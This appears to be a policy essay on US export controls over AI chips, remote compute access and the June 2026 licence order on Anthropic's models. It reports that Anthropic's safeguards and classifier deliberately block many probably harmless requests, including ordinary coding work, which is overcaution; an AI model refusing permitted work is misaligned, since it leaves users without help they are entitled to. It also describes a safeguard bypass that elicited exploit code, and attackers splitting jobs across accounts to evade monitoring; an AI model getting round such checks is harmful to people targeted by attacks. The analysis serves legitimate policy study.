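Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones. The ceiling is a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, more than three times the 2022 limit. Faster chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, exceed the ceiling. According to a related headline in EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), President Trump suggested in November that Blackwell sales might be possible in two or three years.

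The conditions for an H200 licence combine checks on the product and the buyer. According to BIS, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a data-centre company's summary, adds a 25 percent tariff and a cap on volume of 50 percent. (The cap is relative to sales of the same product to US customers.)

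### Renting instead of buying

All of these controls left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in a data centre abroad. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and said so again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. EconoTimes reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that China could have remote access to computing power equal to about a million H100s by the end of 2026, with a range from 680,000 to 1.46 million.

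The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. In November 2026, the executive branch instead used BIS's existing power over the chips.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer listed chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are for a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials review applications case by case.

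A significant volume is more than 12 million TPP, counted across one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,830). At 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they would need over ten years to do 10^26 operations, so nobody is going to train a leading model just under this limit. But DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, which 758 chips could supply in about five months. A company willing to wait that long can train a useful model without any data centre needing a licence, and it might finish sooner by renting from several unlinked data centres.

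Suppose a Norwegian data centre buys 1,000 H100s for European customers, then agrees to rent all of them to a Chinese AI laboratory. The chips don't move, but under US rules a "transfer" includes a change in an item's end use or end user within the same country. The data centre therefore needs a licence before it switches customers, even if it was not the original buyer. If it rents the laboratory only 700 chips, it stays under the limit.

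Of all the rules in these regimes, this one comes closest to controlling what a buyer does after delivery. It depends on the chips remaining under US jurisdiction, and Morrison Foerster points out that the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

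Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must also investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. This is meant to catch, for example, a Singapore company with a Chinese owner. The work is laborious because a private company may have several layers of owners in places that do not publish ownership records.

The second main part of the rule adds a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporters file required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The commerce secretary can add more countries, and BIS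 threatens import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

Chip factories may not know how a customer will use a design, so BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. One way to do this was to have an approved packaging company confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

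| Part of the rule | Item test | User test | Destination test | Use test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres | Listed chips | Headquarters and parent of the data centre's customer | None | Supplying more than 12 million TPP |
| Five added countries | Listed chips | American companies exempt | Yes | None |
| Chip factories | Advanced logic chips | Location and parent of the designer | Indirectly, through the designer's location | Presumed to be for data centres |
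| Recommender exemption | None | None | None | Commercial recommendations |

The last row contains the purest end-use test in the rule. The data-centre licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. In the Norwegian example, a Chinese online shop could rent all 1,000 chips to rank its products.

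Some large Chinese internet companies run shops or video feeds and also train general AI models, and they can use the same chips for both. Recommendation systems are also increasingly similar in design to language models. A tenant could switch from ranking videos to training a chatbot, and the data centre operator would have to detect the change. The operator can probably infer something from how heavily the chips exchange data, but tenants have good commercial reasons not to let it inspect the work itself. The same difficulty arises with DPI rule files, though here it affects only one exemption rather than every sale.

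### Objections and replies

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It expects that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them overseas. That would make it easier to stay under the threshold, because a company can split the running of a model among smaller, separate sites more easily than its training.

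*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" and said it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. The government was also asking American officials for details. The five countries can fairly complain that every non-American buyer within their borders now needs a licence because of what some firms did, which is the usual problem with a destination test. The exemption for American companies makes this worse by giving them an advantage over local competitors.

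Lawyers have objected to BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Companies could rely on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions, and punishing them for deals that were consistent with those opinions would be hard to defend. The drafting was also unusual. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

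John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, answered such complaints before they were made. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the closing of a loophole that China had exploited for years and said that America's most advanced chips were not for sale to China. BIS makes the narrower argument that remote access should follow the same rules as shipment. This is persuasive, because it made little sense to review the sale of an H200 to a company in Shanghai but ignore the same company's rental of a thousand of them in Norway.

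The larger dispute is whether any of these controls help in the long run. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, and others in the industry argue that tighter controls push China to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Anthropic and others who favour tighter controls reply that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, so a lead over the next few years could be decisive.

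*Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030.

| US policy | China struggles to make its own chips | China succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looser, with rentals through large American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, with no H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

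Strict enforcement gives the larger lead in either column, but Huang argues that it makes China succeed. If he is entirely right, the choice is between the bottom right and the top left of the table, which both show a lead of 5. Even then, strict enforcement would help sooner, because Rhodium Group expects it to double the American lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12. Huang's self-reliance argument is therefore much stronger against controls meant to last for decades than against controls meant to buy a few years.

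Strict enforcement is also what the government has found hardest. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department put Megaspeed on the Entity List only after the affair had become public.

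## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models

A foreign customer needs no chips to use an AI model that an American company runs on its own servers. In June 2026 the US government used export controls for the first time to restrict foreign access to such models. It ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

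### From launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block dangerous security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

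The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain the danger.

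Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

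On 26 June Lutnick let named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had first evaluated "diversion risks". Fable 5 stayed under the order until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the order for both models.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers, points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal. Sandvine also got its restrictions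 lifted in exchange for promises, but only after eight months.

### Two accounts of the risk

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. By his account, a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated the bypass, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

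Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards had blocked as a precaution.

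On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this particular bypass. It named the models it had compared, so outsiders could check, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government published no evidence. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and officials may have had other reasons. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. If the report is right, the comparison with other models addresses only part of the government's concern.

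### A catch-all letter that named two products

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter under Part 744 of the EAR, the part that contains the catch-all controls. Such letters commonly concern a company's dealings with particular foreign buyers, such as Chinese chip firms, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*. Lutnick cited two powers. The first, section 744.22, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used the second power before.

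The letter was much broader than the military-intelligence rule on three of the four triggers.

| Trigger | Section 744.22 | The letter of 12 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item | Anything under US export rules | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| End use | Military intelligence | Any |
| End user | Military-intelligence bodies of certain countries | Every foreign person |
| Destination | Certain countries, including China and Russia | Everywhere, including the United States |

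The order's licence requirement cited a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but it also covered a Canadian student who wanted Fable 5 to correct an essay. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it knows of no precedent for using the powers behind the order to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

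The order's breadth can be defended on practical grounds. Anthropic could not pick out a Russian intelligence officer among hundreds of millions of users, so an order covering only such officers might have achieved nothing. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Commerce would have to argue this way, by showing that the safeguards were too weak to rely on. But an officer could also pose as an American, and the order left Americans free to use both models.

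The letter also did not go through most of the usual review. Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities.

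### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

American export rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, called a "deemed export", on the reasoning that people carry knowledge home with them. The rule applies to foreign persons, a category that excludes permanent residents of the United States.

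A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that giving someone a model's weights is probably a release. So the order may have had a sound legal basis as applied to foreign employees who handle weights. Customers never see the weights; they send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back.

The essay gives two reasons why that exchange is probably not a release. First, BIS explained in 2016 that the technology must actually be revealed, and that potential access is not enough. Second, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. Commerce would probably reply that customers can "distil" a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, which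 Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing. Distillation is a good reason to control mass querying, but it hardly makes a single question an export.

BIS's old opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the agency's website in June 2026. The House vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that members thought BIS lacked power over remote access. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access concerns chips and servers, so it does not settle the question for models.

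The Harvard essay mentions an exemption for software that a company has widely disseminated. On its own this looks like a weak defence, because Anthropic never handed out copies, but it creates a problem for Commerce. If letting people use a model counts as releasing it, then Anthropic had arguably released Fable 5 to the general public three days before the order.

Rozenshtein suggested that the order could instead rest on the model's answers. The EAR define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. An answer containing working attack code might therefore be controlled technology, and the user has plainly received it. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and that until someone asks for an answer, there is at most potential access to it. Mayer Brown adds that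 the letter identified no controlled item for which the models were necessary. The theory could support an order against giving foreigners working attack code, but it gives much weaker support to a ban that also covers correcting their essays.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their wording suggests. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while the essay described the order's backing as "novel and uncertain". But Rozenshtein wrote before Bloomberg had published the letter, and he too doubted that remote use is an export.

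### Why Commerce did not use the control list

An entry on the control list would at least have settled whether the models were controlled items. The only candidate was 4E091, which covers model weights, but BIS was not enforcing it. Enforcing it would not have helped much, because foreign customers were using Fable 5 without receiving its weights.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical parameters under 0Y521, a holding category in the control list. Developers would then know in advance which models worry the government. The Harvard essay also discusses sanctions law, under which the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from those sanctions, and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify.

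### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, it called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports.

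Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer thinks companies in its position may get faster and better results this way than in court, and 18 days is faster than most lawsuits. But this means the next developer to get such a letter will know no more about its legality than Anthropic did.

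### Weights, access, answers, users and uses

A government that wants to control a general-purpose model has to decide which part of the transaction to control.

| Object of control | What the control can stop | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | A foreign company running its own copy | Remote customers |
| Access | Remote use by whole groups of people | Permitted users who pass answers on |
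| Answers | Particular dangerous replies | Harm pieced together from innocent-looking replies |
| Named users | Use by anyone the government has not approved, or by anyone it has barred | People using somebody else's account |
| Uses | Attacks, with ordinary work left alone | Users who hide their purpose |

The restrictions on Anthropic's models took three of these forms in under three weeks. The first letter controlled access. The second required a licence for everyone except named organisations, the reverse of the Entity List. By the end, the main restriction was on the models' answers. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and replies, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

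Approving users by name suits Mythos 5, which a few critical-infrastructure operators need, but it can't work for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a broader shift from controlling AI "artifacts", such as weights and hardware, to controlling who uses a model and what for. That is the shift from item-based to end-use control, but unlike a supplier of network equipment, the supplier of an AI model is present every time the customer uses the product.

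### What a capability threshold would measure

A count of training operations, like the one in 4E091, gives Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same score, even though Anthropic considered only one of them safe for the public. A threshold based on abilities seems more sensible, but someone has to decide which abilities to test.

Suppose officials give 100 hacking tasks to an invented model and to its best freely available rival.

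| What they test | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| The model without safeguards | 80 |
| The model with safeguards | 2 |
| The model with safeguards, after a narrow bypass | 10 |
| The rival | 12 |

With a threshold of 50, the model needs a licence if officials test it without safeguards, but not if they test it with safeguards. Testing without safeguards measures a version of the model that the public cannot use. A result with safeguards may be out of date as soon as someone finds a better way to bypass them, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model immune to bypasses. The scores also depend on how skilfully the testers write their prompts.

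Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, distinguishes two approaches. Under a capability-based approach, officials restrict a model because it has a dangerous ability, regardless of what else is on the market. Under an incremental-risk approach, they ask what the model adds to the tools attackers already have. In the example, the bypass adds little because the rival completes more tasks than the bypassed model, though the tasks may be different. Anthropic defended Fable 5 with a similar incremental-risk argument.

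The incremental approach avoids pointless restrictions, but it requires officials to know what every other model in the world can do. Hoefer also makes the good counterargument that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models, sometimes with their safeguards removed. In June 2026, no published standard specified which test results would lead to which restrictions.

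Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started to draft a scale for rating bypasses. It would measure how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. This comes closer to measuring the risk of the product as people use it. However, developers have a reason to give bypasses of their own models low scores, so the scale would need outside testers.

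### What a hosting provider can see and stop

When Blue Coat learned that its filters were in Syria, it could stop updates but could not switch the devices off. Anthropic, by contrast, ended all use of two models within hours. It can also refuse a single request, close a single account, or change the safeguards for every customer at once. The supplier of a hosted model keeps the equivalent of a deep packet inspection (DPI) device's rule file.

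The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls cannot work on a hosted model because it has no serial number to track and no site to inspect. The institute is right that providers know little about who their users are, since an account may need only an email address and a virtual private network hides the user's location. But a provider can read its customers' requests, so it knows far more than any equipment vendor about how its product is used.

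It still cannot determine why the customer is asking. A defender who wants to repair a program and an attacker who wants to break into it may both ask for a list of its flaws. Anthropic therefore deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and it increased this blocking for Fable 5. The new classifier blocks even more ordinary coding work. This is a mild form of over-coverage, because a weaker model answers the blocked request and the customer doesn't wait weeks for a licence. An attacker can also divide a job into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts or providers.

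The monitoring reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, and admits that this policy has hurt it with customers. HSF Kramer found that during the shutdown Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. A hospital or law firm abroad might reasonably hesitate to leave confidential material with an American company on those terms, especially one that has promised to report malicious activity to the US government.

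A classifier that scans every request and blocks some of them does much the same job as a DPI device. Anthropic uses it to stop cyberattacks, but a government that controlled a hosting provider could use similar software to find people who ask about banned newspapers. Reddie is concerned that the companies themselves become gatekeepers for an important technology, while their commercial interests may differ from the public's.

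None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights. Users can then remove the safeguards and run their own copies without the developer seeing their requests. The developer cannot recall the copies, and Reddie observes that nobody can practically contain them. A strict rule for hosted models may therefore push some users towards open ones. How much that matters depends on how far open models lag behind hosted ones.

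### Proposals for customer checks and licensing

The government had proposed some customer checks before the Anthropic order. Faegre Drinker reports that guidance published with the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 gave American cloud providers a new red flag for cases where they train an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. The check made sense there because the provider knows the customer and hands over the weights only once. It did not cover people who only use a finished model.

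An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release. Developers and officials can also choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, which makes the system less voluntary. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners.

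Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for mandatory rules days before the letter arrived. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write the rules. MLex reports that when Kessler was asked whether the administration would publish industry-wide standards, he answered, "I think that's going to happen."

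These proposals mostly classify models and customers rather than uses. A true use-based licence would let a customer do chemistry homework but require approval for testing a bank's defences. Few people could list in advance everything they will ask a general-purpose model, and a dishonest customer would not declare a planned attack. Tiers of access look more workable. Everyone gets a model with strict safeguards, and a security team that proves its identity and its job gets a model with looser safeguards. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos was already a simple version of this.

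The R Street Institute objects that "know your customer" rules come from banking law and do not apply to AI companies, though Congress could change that. The institute's practical objections are harder to answer, because a passport check does not stop an American from forwarding the model's answers to someone abroad. It also objects that the government singled out Anthropic, which it was already fighting in court over military uses of the company's models, but did not restrict GPT-5.5.

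Another objection is commercial. The administration has a programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, who used to advise it on AI, told Axios that removing the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" from all foreign use made the strategy behind that programme irrelevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). A foreign company choosing a supplier now has to allow for suddenly losing access, with no explanation and no date for getting it back.
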